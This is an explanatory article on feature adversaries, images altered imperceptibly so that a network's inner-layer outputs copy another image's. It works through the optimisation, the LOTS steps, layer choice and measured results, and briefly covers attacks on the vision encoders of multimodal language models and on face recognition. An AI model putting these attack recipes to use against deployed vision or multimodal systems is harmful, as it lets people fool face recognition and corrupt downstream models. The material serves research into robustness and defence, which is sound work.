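# Feature adversaries: adversarial images that copy another image's filter outputs

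## Filter outputs and adversarial images

A feature adversary is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that people don't notice, but that produces almost the same numbers inside a neural network as a quite different image. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. In one of their examples, an altered photograph of a car still looks like the same car, but the numbers it produces in the network's inner layers are almost identical to those that a photograph of a dog produces. The car is the source image, which must keep looking the same, and the dog is the guide image, whose inner-layer numbers the attacker copies.

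Feature adversaries are one kind of adversarial image, which is an image with small, deliberate changes that cause a network to make a mistake. Most attackers care only about the final label from a classifier, a network that sorts images into named categories. Sabour and colleagues called the images these attackers make label adversaries, to distinguish them from their own feature adversaries. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, implements feature adversaries as a separate method, and the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) draws the same distinction to explain them.

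### What a convolutional filter computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a block of numbers, does simple arithmetic on it using constants called weights, and passes a new block to the next layer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The first block is the image itself. A colour photograph of 227 × 227 pixels is a block of 227 × 227 × 3 numbers, since each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue.

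A convolutional network gets its name from layers that slide small filters over their input. A filter, or kernel, is a little grid of weights, often 3 × 3. The recipe, which Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, lay out with diagrams, is to multiply each weight by the input number underneath it, add up the products, write down the sum as one output number, and move the filter along. Suppose a grey image in which every row reads 9 9 1 1 9, with 9 for bright and 1 for dark, and a filter in which every row reads 1 0 −1:

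```
image          filter       output          after ReLU
9 9 1 1 9      1 0 -1       24  24 -24      24  24   0
9 9 1 1 9      1 0 -1       24  24 -24      24  24   0
9 9 1 1 9      1 0 -1       24  24 -24      24  24   0
9 9 1 1 9
9 9 1 1 9
```

In the top left position, the filter covers three rows of 9 9 1. Each row gives 9×1 + 9×0 + 1×(−1) = 8, so the first output is 24. One step to the right, the rows are 9 1 1 and the output is again 24. At the last position, they are 1 1 9 and the output is −24. This filter detects vertical edges. Its output is strongly positive where bright pixels are to the left of dark ones, strongly negative where they are to the right, and zero where the brightness stays the same. The output is 3 × 3 because a filter three pixels wide fits in three places along a row of five. In general, an input of side i and a filter of side k that moves s pixels at a time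 (its stride) give an output of side (i − k)/s + 1, rounded down.

The layer then adds a constant to each sum and applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU). ReLU, written max(0, x), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the example, −24 becomes 0, so this filter's output no longer shows the dark-to-bright edge. Detecting that edge requires another filter, such as one with the signs reversed.

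These filters are learned from data rather than written by hand. The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* shows this with a small edge filter whose weights are 1 and −1. A computer starts with random weights and, given only an image and the filter's output for that image, learns weights of 1.04 and −0.93 in ten training steps.

A real layer has many filters, and each one makes its own grid of outputs, called a feature map, an activation map or simply the filter's output. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) write the output of a layer with K filters as a W × H × K block, where W and H are the width and height of each map. They note that each filter's output is itself a kind of image. They also describe the attack of Sabour and colleagues as one that generates images to "match the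 convolutional filter outputs as well as perturbing the data".

The blocks of filter outputs can be larger than the image itself. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest, has 96 filters in its first layer. Each filter is 11 × 11 × 3, where the 3 covers the three colours, and it moves four pixels at a time. By the formula above, an image side of 227 pixels gives an output side of (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55, so the first layer turns an image of 154,587 numbers into a block of 55 × 55 × 96, or 290,400 numbers.

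### From edges to content

The second layer applies its filters to the first layer's maps, the third to the second layer's maps, and so on. With each layer, a larger area of the image can influence a single number. After two layers of 2 × 2 filters, each number depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, which Dive into Deep Learning calls the number's receptive field. Pooling layers, which keep only the largest or the average value in each small window, shrink the maps and make receptive fields grow faster.

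Later filters draw on a wider area of the image, so they can pick out more complicated things. The first layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier from Google, consists mostly of filters for edges and colour contrasts. A few layers later there are filters for curves, small circles and fur, and soon after that, crude filters for eyes and small heads. These stages overlap, and many filters have no simple description. The layers at the end are fully connected, meaning that every number depends on every number in the previous layer, and they no longer have a grid. The last layer gives one score for each possible label.

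Early layers also lose little information. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports that they are largely invertible, meaning that one can recover something close to the original picture from a layer's output alone. Late layers output far fewer numbers. Here are the layer sizes for Caffenet, the close relative of AlexNet that Sabour and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

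| Layer of Caffenet | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227 × 227 × 3 | 154,587 |
| Conv2 (second convolutional layer) | 27 × 27 × 256 | 186,624 |
| Conv3 (third convolutional layer) | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 |
| Pool5 (pooling after the fifth) | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 |
| FC7 (fully connected) | 4,096 | 4,096 |

### Representations and the distance between them

An image's representation in a layer is the list of all that layer's outputs for the image, usually written φ_k(I) for image I and layer k. In Caffenet's FC7, for example, each image is represented as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The definition applies to any network with layers, convolutional or not.

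In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images the network had not trained on and collected those that most strongly activated one unit of a layer. They then did the same for a random mixture of all the layer's units. The images in each collection had obvious things in common, and the single units did no better than the random mixtures. This evidence is weak because it relies on judging rows of pictures by eye, but it suggests that the information is in the layer as a whole rather than in individual units, which is a good reason to compare whole representations.

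Comparing two representations requires a distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists, so it ignores their overall size. In the small example above, halving the image's contrast, so that each row is 7 7 3 3 7, reduces the filter's outputs after ReLU from 24 24 0 to 12 12 0. The Euclidean distance between the two representations is about 29, but the cosine distance is zero because one is an exact multiple of the other. Shifting the original image one pixel to the right instead changes the outputs to 0 24 24, which are at a Euclidean distance of about 59 and a cosine distance of 0.5 from the original.

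Sabour and colleagues designed their attack to reduce Euclidean distance. They use cosine distance to find an image's fifty nearest neighbours, because they doubt that Euclidean distance measures similarity meaningfully at that range in a layer with as many dimensions as Pool5.

### The label attack

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues is better known for its other finding, that tiny changes to an image can give it almost any label. Let x be the image, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, let r be the change, and let l be the label that the attacker wants. Ideally the attacker would find the smallest r for which the network labels x + r as l. That is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with an easier problem:

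minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is the same sort of quantity that training reduces, and it falls as the network gives label l a higher probability. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the first term keeps the altered image close to the original and the second pulls it towards the wanted label, with the constant c setting the balance. A computer works out how the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker (the gradient), adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. The process resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Szegedy and colleagues used a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS, in a version that keeps every pixel within its allowed range.

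They then repeated the procedure with different values of c. Their paper describes a search for the smallest c that produces the wanted label. This appears to be a mistake, because c multiplies the size of the change, so the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces that label.

The attack succeeded on every image tested, in every network studied. It made AlexNet classify randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich" every time. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or under 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple network still recognised about half of the digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It recognised none of the digits altered by the attack, although the attack's distortion was only about one sixteenth as large.

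Adversarial images can fool linear classifiers, which have no inner layers, as well as deep networks. In the same paper, distortions of 0.06 to 0.14 fooled linear classifiers on the digits, compared with 0.06 for networks with two inner layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the same point.

### What the attacker wants, may change and knows

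The ostrich attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, which can make it look more impressive than it is. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of ImageNet, whose categories include both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack that makes the classifier mistake one for the other counts as a success, though the error hardly matters. A feature adversary has a narrower target than a category, because the attacker tries to copy the filter outputs of one particular image.

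Every attack also needs a rule for how much the image may change. Szegedy and colleagues penalized the total size of the change. Most later work instead limits the change to each colour value to at most δ, on a scale of 0 to 255 unless stated otherwise. This pixel limit is a bound on the L∞ norm of the change. An attacker can enforce it by clipping, which means resetting any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range after each step.

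In a 227 × 227 colour image, changing every value by 2 has about the same Euclidean size as changing a single 9 × 9 patch by 50. The first change is invisible and the second may well be visible, but only a limit on the change to each pixel distinguishes them. Sabour and colleagues mostly set this limit to δ = 10, which they found left negligible visible distortion. They claimed that the pixel limit models human eyesight better than the Euclidean measure that others often used, but not that it is the best model.

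Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights and so compute its gradients, as Szegedy and colleagues did. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the network's outputs. One option is then a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the image on a network they have full access to and tries it on the target.

Adversarial images made for one network can also fool another, which was a surprise in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training digits. Images made to fool the first network caused a 5.9% error rate in the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With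 an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) notes that success rates are nearly always lower on the unseen network than on the one the attacker had access to.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Li and Li saw the need to consider such attacks while building a detector for adversarial images. They found that adversarial images often had extreme values along the directions in a late layer where ordinary images vary least, and a classifier they trained on these values separated adversarial from ordinary images with more than 99% accuracy. They dropped the idea after realising that these directions have almost no effect on the label, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the extreme values and still cause a wrong label.

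Wiyatno and colleagues recount how defensive distillation, at one time the leading defence, fell to a new attack within a year, and how a group of defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 failed shortly after they were accepted. Many of these only hid the gradients that attackers use to find adversarial images, and the images still existed. A defence that has faced only attackers who did not know about it has therefore only been tested weakly. The same is true of adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) when the attacks are weak.

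### What a wrong label leaves open

All the attacks described so far target the label. Sabour and colleagues thought it might not be surprising that this is easy, because the region of representation space that belongs to one label is large and may be unbounded. An altered photograph of a car can cross into the "ostrich" region and still have a representation unlike that of any real ostrich. A stronger result already existed for hand-designed features. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* describes earlier work by Tatu and colleagues, which showed that a little added noise can give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, an older method for describing image patches.

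When a network mislabels an image, we know only that its final output is wrong. Can an attacker also make the inner layers produce the outputs they would give for a different image?

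## The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker can do this with two changes to the label attack. Sabour and colleagues replace the loss for a wrong label with the distance to the guide's representation, and they replace the penalty on the size of the change with a fixed pixel limit. Write I_s for the source image, I_g for the guide image and k for the layer the attacker has picked. The feature adversary is the image I that solves this problem:

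```
minimise     ‖φ_k(I) − φ_k(I_g)‖²
subject to   no colour value of I differing from I_s by more than δ
```

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, so the attack minimises the sum of the squared differences between the two images' outputs in layer k.

The attack searches for an image whose filter outputs match the guide's as closely as possible, subject to a limit on how much the pixels may change. An image that exceeds the limit is not a solution, however closely it matches the guide, and staying well within the limit does not make a solution better.

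The optimisation doesn't use class labels. The adversarial images nearly always get the guide's label, but as a by-product of copying its representation. Layers after k don't affect the optimisation either, so the attacker needs only the weights up to layer k. An attacker can therefore target an encoder, a network that turns images into representations for other systems, without knowing what those systems do.

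Li and Li describe the attack as matching the filter outputs "as well as perturbing the data", which leaves unclear which of the two is the goal. Their word "convolutional" is also too narrow, since Sabour and colleagues ran their largest experiment on FC7, a fully connected layer. Wiyatno and colleagues require the guide to belong to a different class from the source, but the formula works without this requirement. If the source and guide were photographs of similar cars, the attacker could still copy the guide's representation, but the label would probably stay the same.

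### Two filters and a hundred pixels

A small example shows how this differs from a label attack. Take a grey image of 100 pixels and a layer with just two filters, A and B, each covering the whole image. The representation is then two numbers. Every weight is +1 or −1, and A and B have the same sign at 50 pixels and opposite signs at the other 50. The guide's output for A is 600 higher than the source's, and its output for B is 200 lower, so the two representations are √(600² + 200²) ≈ 632 apart. (ReLU is left out to keep the arithmetic simple.)

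Suppose the attacker moves every pixel in the direction of A's sign there, brighter where A has +1 and darker where it has −1. Each unit of change then raises A's output by 1. It also raises B's output by 1 where the signs agree, and lowers it by 1 where they disagree. If the agreeing pixels change by a and the disagreeing ones by d, an exact copy requires

```
filter A:   50a + 50d =  600
filter B:   50a − 50d = −200
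```

The solution is a = 4 and d = 8. Both outputs now equal the guide's, and no pixel has changed by more than 8, which is within the usual limit of 10.

Suppose a classifier on top of this layer changes its label once A's output minus B's output has risen by 300. An attacker who only wants to change the label can ignore the agreeing pixels, because they move both outputs together. Changing the 50 disagreeing pixels by 3 raises A by 150 and lowers B by 150, which raises the difference by the required 300. But A is still 450 away from the guide's value and B is 50 away, so the remaining distance is about 453. Dividing by the original 632 gives a distance ratio of 0.72, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no progress.

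The label attack changes half as many pixels as the exact copy, and each by much less, but it gets only about a quarter of the way to the guide. The exact copy also changes the label, since it raises the difference between A and B by 800.

### Searching for the image

With a real network, the distance to the guide is a complicated function of some 150,000 colour values, so the attacker has to search step by step instead of solving two equations by hand.

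Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, which was also used in the first label attacks. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel, but not how far. L-BFGS compares the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how quickly the slope is changing, then uses that estimate to choose better steps. The pixel limit δ sets the range for each colour value, so with δ = 10 a value of 120 can move between 110 and 130. In one set of experiments they limited the solver to 500 iterations. It may not find the best image within the pixel limit, because the distance function can have many separate low points.

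They did not tune δ for each image, and used values above 10 only for layers close to the input. Their opening examples use 5 for FC7, 10 for Pool5 and 15 for Conv3.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, wanted to attack face recognition systems on a large scale and considered L-BFGS too expensive for that. Their algorithm, layerwise origin-target synthesis or LOTS, uses plain gradient steps:

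1. Compute the gradient of half the squared distance between the image's representation and the target.
2. Divide the whole gradient by its largest entry, ignoring signs, so that the biggest change to any pixel is exactly 1.
3. Subtract the result from the image and clip the values to the range 0 to 255.
4. Round a copy of the image to whole numbers, and stop if that copy is close enough to the target. Otherwise return to step 1 with the unrounded image.

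The algorithm should keep the unrounded image between steps, because many changes in a single step are smaller than half a brightness level and would be lost if it rounded after each step. Tests should use the rounded copy, since image files store whole numbers.

In the two-filter example, the slope is proportional to 600 − 200 = 400 at the agreeing pixels and to 600 + 200 = 800 at the disagreeing ones. LOTS divides by the largest slope, so each step moves these pixels by 0.5 and 1. The proportions stay the same as the gap closes, so after eight steps the pixels have moved by exactly 4 and 8. In a real network, the proportions would change from step to step as ReLUs switch on and off.

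LOTS has no pixel limit. It stops when the copy of the filter outputs is close enough to fool the system under attack. For the face recognition systems of Rozsa and colleagues, that meant a Euclidean distance below 630.46 or a cosine distance below 0.1544, the thresholds at which those systems wrongly accept one impostor in a thousand. A LOTS image may therefore copy the filter outputs much less closely than the images of Sabour and colleagues do. Only a cap of 500 steps limits how visible the changes become. In the experience of Rozsa and colleagues, changes became highly visible beyond that point. They measured visibility afterwards with a score that aligns the original and altered images and then compares their structure.

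The fastest version takes a single step. Sabour and colleagues describe it in their supplement as the counterpart of a well-known fast label attack. It computes the gradient of the distance once, keeps only the signs, and changes every colour value by the full δ in the direction that brings the representation closer. This discards the information about which pixels need a small change and which need a large one. Here is its result in the two-filter example, compared with the best image that the same limit allows.

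| Pixel limit δ | Distance ratio, best possible image | Distance ratio, one signed step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.71 |

Up to a limit of 4, taking a single step loses nothing, because every pixel should change by the full limit anyway. Beyond that, the single step pushes the agreeing pixels too far, and raising the limit further soon makes the copy worse. Many small steps avoid most of this problem. According to its technical report, the CleverHans library's version takes a step size, a number of steps and a layer as settings. These are the settings of a repeated gradient attack, although the same passage of the report describes the original L-BFGS method.

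Later work still uses the raw gradient. *FAME* (2026), a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers and face recognition systems, uses LOTS and notes that it changes each pixel by its own amount, unlike attacks that use only the gradient's sign.

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a second network, a generator, to produce the change for any image, while the weights of the attacked encoder stay fixed. Training the generator is slow, but afterwards each new image needs only one pass through it.

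### Which layer, and how much of it

If a network's layers form a simple chain, every layer after k depends only on the output of layer k. An adversarial image that exactly matches the other image at layer k therefore also matches it at every later layer and gets the same label. Earlier layers can differ, and for a feature adversary they must differ somewhere, because the image still looks like the source. An approximate match at layer k does not guarantee a match later, because later layers can either shrink or amplify the remaining difference.

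Late layers are easier to target because they have fewer outputs to match and are close to the label. Earlier layers are harder, and Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger pixel changes to have any success with them.

Recent attackers often match several layers at once, mostly because they want their images to work on networks they have not seen. Images matched only at the final layer of the available network can work poorly on others. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) matches selected intermediate layers as well as the final one. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) targets language models that accept images. It computes the gradient that each candidate layer would give on the unaltered image, compares it with the gradient from the final layer, and keeps a spread of layers whose gradients agree best. *Anti-I2V* (2026) alters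 a person's photograph so that it resembles an unrelated picture in the layers of a video generator, which is meant to stop others from animating the photograph.

An attack can also match only part of a layer. *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* (2019), which attacks networks that predict where people will look in a picture, compares the image with its guide on 32 evenly chosen feature maps out of a layer's 1,024. This takes much less computation, but the attack does not directly optimise the other 992 maps to match.

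### A guide image or any list of numbers

The formula uses the guide image only to get φ_k(I_g), a list of numbers. Any other list of the right length could replace it, and Rozsa and colleagues say that the target "can be chosen without any constraints". In their face experiments, the target was usually an average over the representations of up to 50 photographs of one person, so it did not come from any single image. They also applied LOTS to the network's last layer, with a target of 1 for the person they wanted and 0 for everyone else, which makes it a label attack. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) likewise applies LOTS to the scores just before the final probabilities, but expands the initials as "logits optimized targeting system".

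An attacker who chooses the list of target outputs freely may choose one that no image produces. Taking the list from a guide image avoids this problem, because the guide itself produces exactly those outputs, but this doesn't guarantee that another image within δ of the source also produces them.

The choice of target also affects how much damage the attack does. *PA-Attack* (2026) compared targets in an attack on the vision encoders of large models that handle both images and text. It scored each attack by how badly the downstream model failed, averaged over three image-description and question-answering tests. Its standard attack scored 78.1%. Steering towards the most similar image in a reference set lowered the score to 61.4%, while steering towards the most distant of a set of prototypes, vectors that each represent a group of images, raised it to 82.9%. This makes sense, because a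 nearby target pulls the representation back towards something like the original. The score does not measure how closely the attack copied its target.

### Distances, limits and penalties

Squared Euclidean distance is the standard choice of objective, partly because its gradient is simple. It gives most weight to the filters with the largest outputs, so a filter whose outputs run into the hundreds can dominate one whose outputs stay near 1, even if the second matters more to later layers. Cosine distance has the same bias. LOTS can use both, minimising Euclidean distance and using cosine distance to decide when to stop.

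Euclidean distance in a layer is not always a useful measure. When Sabour and colleagues attacked a copy of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search in FC7 often ended far from the guide. Matching the class scores in the layer above still worked. They suspected that retraining had distorted FC7 so that distances in it no longer meant much, but they did not test this.

The other choice is between a hard limit on the size of the change and a penalty for it. With a penalty, as in the first label attacks, the attacker minimises the distance to the guide plus a constant c times the size of the change. In the two-filter example, with the squared Euclidean size of the change and c = 100, the best image changes the agreeing pixels by 2 and the disagreeing ones by 4, for a distance ratio of 0.5. A hard limit of 4 lets both groups change by 4, for a ratio of 0.45. The penalty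 shrinks every change in proportion, whereas the limit lets each pixel change by whatever amount up to 4 best reduces the distance.

A hard limit is also easier to report and compare, because the attacker knows the largest possible change in advance, whereas with a penalty it is known only after the search. But a penalty can use any measure of visibility that has a gradient. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* adds a loss for image quality to its Euclidean match, and *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Saliency Models* adds a term for how similar the altered and original images look.

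### When an exact match is out of reach

Two filters over 100 pixels give two equations in 100 unknowns, so many different images have the same outputs. Each extra filter that isn't a weighted sum of the others adds an equation. With 100 such filters, only the guide has the guide's outputs, so no image within δ of a different-looking source can match them exactly.

Real early layers are in roughly this position. Caffenet's Conv2 has about a fifth more outputs than the image has colour values. ReLU loosens the constraints a little, because where the guide's output is 0 the attacker only has to bring the sum to 0 or below. So counting outputs and colour values can't prove that an exact match fails in such a layer, though it usually does. Because early layers are largely invertible, an image with nearly the guide's outputs there should look much like the guide. The attacker can still get closer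 to the guide's outputs. At δ = 10, Sabour and colleagues cut the distance to about two thirds of its starting value in Conv2, compared with about an eighth in FC7.

Having fewer outputs than pixels isn't enough either. If filters A and B agree in sign at 90 pixels and disagree at only 10, the same target, +600 and −200, requires changing the agreeing pixels by about 2.2 and the disagreeing ones by 40, because only those ten can push the two outputs apart. If each pixel can change by at most 10, the best distance ratio is 0.67.

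Equal distances in a layer can therefore require very different amounts of pixel change. *JMA* (2024) bases an attack on this. It computes how much each output changes with each pixel (the Jacobian), and uses this to measure the distance between two representations by the pixel change needed to get from one to the other. The attacker then targets the closest representation by this measure that gives the desired label. In the first example, that is +150 and −150, where the label attack ended up. LOTS instead targets the representation of an image the attacker has picked, however large a change that takes. *JMA* therefore makes smaller changes, but it doesn't copy any particular image's representation.

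### Filter outputs as a budget

In everything so far, filter outputs are a target for the attacker to reach. Other attacks use them as a budget, a limit on how far the altered image may move from its source, in place of the limit on pixels. The two uses are easy to confuse. Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, presented at the 2022 CVPR conference, describe the attack of Sabour and colleagues as minimising the internal distance "between normal and adversarial inputs". That is true if the normal input is the guide. If a reader takes it to be the source, the attack is backwards, since a feature adversary ends up far from its source in the chosen layer. (A third family of attacks pushes the outputs away from the source with no particular destination.)

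The budget idea rests on the finding that distances between filter outputs agree fairly well with what people see. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). To compute it:

1. Put both images through the same network and record the outputs of several layers.
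2. At each position in a layer, take the list of all filters' outputs there and scale it to length 1.
3. Multiply each filter's values by a weight, and add up the squared differences between the two images.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

The scaling removes differences in overall strength. If a position has outputs 3 and 4 in one image and 6 and 8 in the other, both pairs scale to 0.6 and 0.8, and the difference is zero. If the second image has 4 and 3 instead, they scale to 0.8 and 0.6, and the position contributes 0.08 before weighting.

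Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing people a 64 × 64 pixel image patch and two distorted versions of it and asking which version was closer to the original. Filter outputs from three ordinary classifiers, without any fitted weights, scored 67.0% to 68.9% on agreement with these choices. Older measures, including plain Euclidean distance between pixels, scored 63.1% to 63.8%. A person would score about 73.9%, because people often disagree with one another. Filter outputs close roughly half of the gap between the older measures and people. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, so most of the benefit comes from training.

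Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into an attacker's limit. They drop the fitted weights and take a square root at the end, and then solve this problem:

```
maximise     (highest score of any wrong label) − (score of the true label)
subject to   LPIPS distance between I and I_s at most ε
```

Compared with the feature adversary, the label is back in the goal and the filter outputs have moved into the constraint. A pixel limit is easy to enforce by clipping, but there is no equally simple way to bring an image back inside a limit defined by a neural network. One of their two attacks does this approximately after every step. The stronger one uses a penalty that is zero while the image is within the limit and then grows in proportion to the amount by which the image exceeds it, and it adjusts the penalty's weight until the image fits. It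 cut even the most resistant classifier in their ImageNet experiments to 2.4% accuracy.

LPIPS can use the network under attack or a separate one. In the first case, the attacker has to change the label the network gives the image while leaving the filter outputs nearly unchanged. By contrast, a feature adversary's outputs in the chosen layer have moved most of the way to another image's.

To check that the budget matches what people can see, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether they were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance measured by AlexNet. Because this correlation compares averages for whole groups of attacked images, it can hide large errors on individual ones. Feature adversaries,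 for example, look like their source image but have inner representations far from it, so an LPIPS budget excludes some changes that nobody would notice.

Xu and colleagues set a separate limit on how much each filter output can change. They first allowed every output to change by the same fixed amount, which gave very noisy images. The problem is that a shift of 1 matters much more for an output that is usually near 0, and is currently near 0, than for one that has already reached 15.

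The attacker records how each output is distributed over the training images and limits its movement in percentiles. For example, if an output follows a standard normal distribution and the budget is 10 percentage points, a value of 0, the median, may move between the 40th and 60th percentiles, or about −0.25 to 0.25. A value of 2 may fall to about 1.16 and rise without limit, since only about 2% of values lie above it. The attacker measures the outputs before ReLU, because ReLU would hide large changes among negative values, and adds to the label loss a penalty that grows steeply as an output nears the edge of its range.

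Their main test was on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, a deep image classifier. They compared their attack with a standard label attack under a pixel limit, and showed people each altered image beside its original for five seconds, asking which one looked unreal. At one setting, their attack pushed the true label out of the network's top five guesses for 97% of images, and people took the altered image for the real one 36% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. At a similar level of visibility, the pixel-limited attack succeeded 37% of the time.

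People picked out the altered images in nearly two thirds of the pairs, so the changes are hard to spot but not invisible. Some pixels changed by more than a fifth of the brightness range, far more than any usual pixel limit allows. The changes mostly followed shapes and textures already in the picture, where people are less likely to notice them. The comparison favours the new attack somewhat, because adversarial training generally prepares a network for pixel-limited attacks.

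## Measurements on networks open to the attacker

Sabour and colleagues had the weights of every network they attacked, so their results show how well the search works when the attacker has full access to the network. Most of their experiments use Caffenet and photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories.

The simplest experiment used 100 random pairs of source and guide images. Each source image was altered to match the guide's outputs in Caffenet's FC7 layer, with no pixel changed by more than 10. None of the 100 altered images kept the source's label when Caffenet classified them, and 95% took the guide's. The result was the same whether or not Caffenet had trained on the source images. With only 100 pairs, the true rate of keeping the source's label could still be as high as about 3%, but other networks gave similar results. Between 97% and 100% of the altered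 images took the guide's label on AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S and two versions of AlexNet trained partly or wholly on photographs of places.

Label changes are weak evidence that the copying worked, because a label attack causes them too. Sabour and colleagues therefore reconstructed pictures from the layer outputs of their altered images. Pictures from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. In almost all cases the change began at the layer they had attacked. Images matched at Conv3 gave a mixture of source and guide when reconstructed from that layer. The altered images showed no visible trace of the guide.

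### How close the copies come

A larger test at FC7 used more than 20,000 pairs. The range of source images was narrow, though, with only 20 images, each combined with guides from all 1,000 classes. Tests at other layers, which take longer to attack, used 2,000 pairs.

With a pixel limit of only 5, the search failed to bring the distance ratio below 0.8 in just 0.1% of the FC7 pairs. The averages are more informative, and they depend heavily on the layer:

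| Pixel limit δ | Distance ratio, Conv2 | Distance ratio, FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Even at a limit of δ = 25, where the changes become visible, the copy in Conv2 is worse than the copy in FC7 at δ = 5. Most of the improvement in FC7 occurs by δ = 10, which supports the choice of that value.

To interpret a distance ratio of 0.12, Sabour and colleagues compared the FC7 distances with those between natural images. The altered image was often closer to the guide than any other image was, and much closer than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. It had also moved far from its source. At δ = 10, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

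Raw distances can mislead where some regions of the representation space are more crowded than others, so they also compared neighbours. They counted how many of the adversary's three nearest neighbours were also among the guide's three, leaving the guide itself out of the adversary's list. They then measured the crowding around each of the two points by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours, and ranked the point by that measure against all the training images of its class. The rank gap is the difference between the adversary's rank and the guide's, in percentile points. Each row of this table comes from 100 pairs at δ = 10.

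| Network | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median rank gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffenet | 71% | 95% | 6.0 |
| AlexNet | 72% | 97% | 5.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |
| VGG CNN-S | 84% | 100% | 3.3 |
| AlexNet, trained on places | 91% | 100% | 1.2 |
| AlexNet, trained on places and objects | 85% | 100% | 1.3 |

The medians hide some poor copies. In the worst Caffenet pair the ranks differed by about 65 percentile points.

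### Does the copy look like a natural image's representation?

A copy can be close to the guide and still be unusual, for instance if it differs from the guide in a direction in which natural images never differ from one another. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this, both starting from the guide's nearest neighbours. They used 15 of the nearest 20, picked at random, as reference points and the other five as a comparison group of close neighbours. The neighbours ranked 41st to 50th formed a second comparison group.

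One test fits a local Gaussian model, a bell-shaped distribution, to the 15 reference points. The method, probabilistic PCA, finds the few directions in which the points spread most and treats the remaining variation as noise of equal size in all directions. The researchers then centre the model on the guide and compute the likelihood of each other point relative to the guide, which always scores highest because it is at the centre. The adversaries fitted the model well, and the results looked much the same whether or not the network had trained on the guide image, so memorisation of training images doesn't explain them.

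The other test, angular consistency, doesn't assume any shape for the cloud. It compares the directions in which the reference points lie when viewed from the guide and when viewed from the candidate point z:

```
Ω(z, g) = average, over the reference points x, of cos(angle between x − z and x − g)
```

Suppose the guide is on a flat field with four reference points one unit away, to the north, south, east and west. For a candidate half a unit east of the guide, the directions to the reference points hardly change, and the score is 0.95. For a candidate ten units east, all four reference points lie to the west, and the score falls to 0.05. The test detects points far from the natural images because those images all lie on one side of them. Its results closely resembled those of the Gaussian test, and Sabour and colleagues concluded that the adversaries are ordinary members of the guide's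 neighbourhood.

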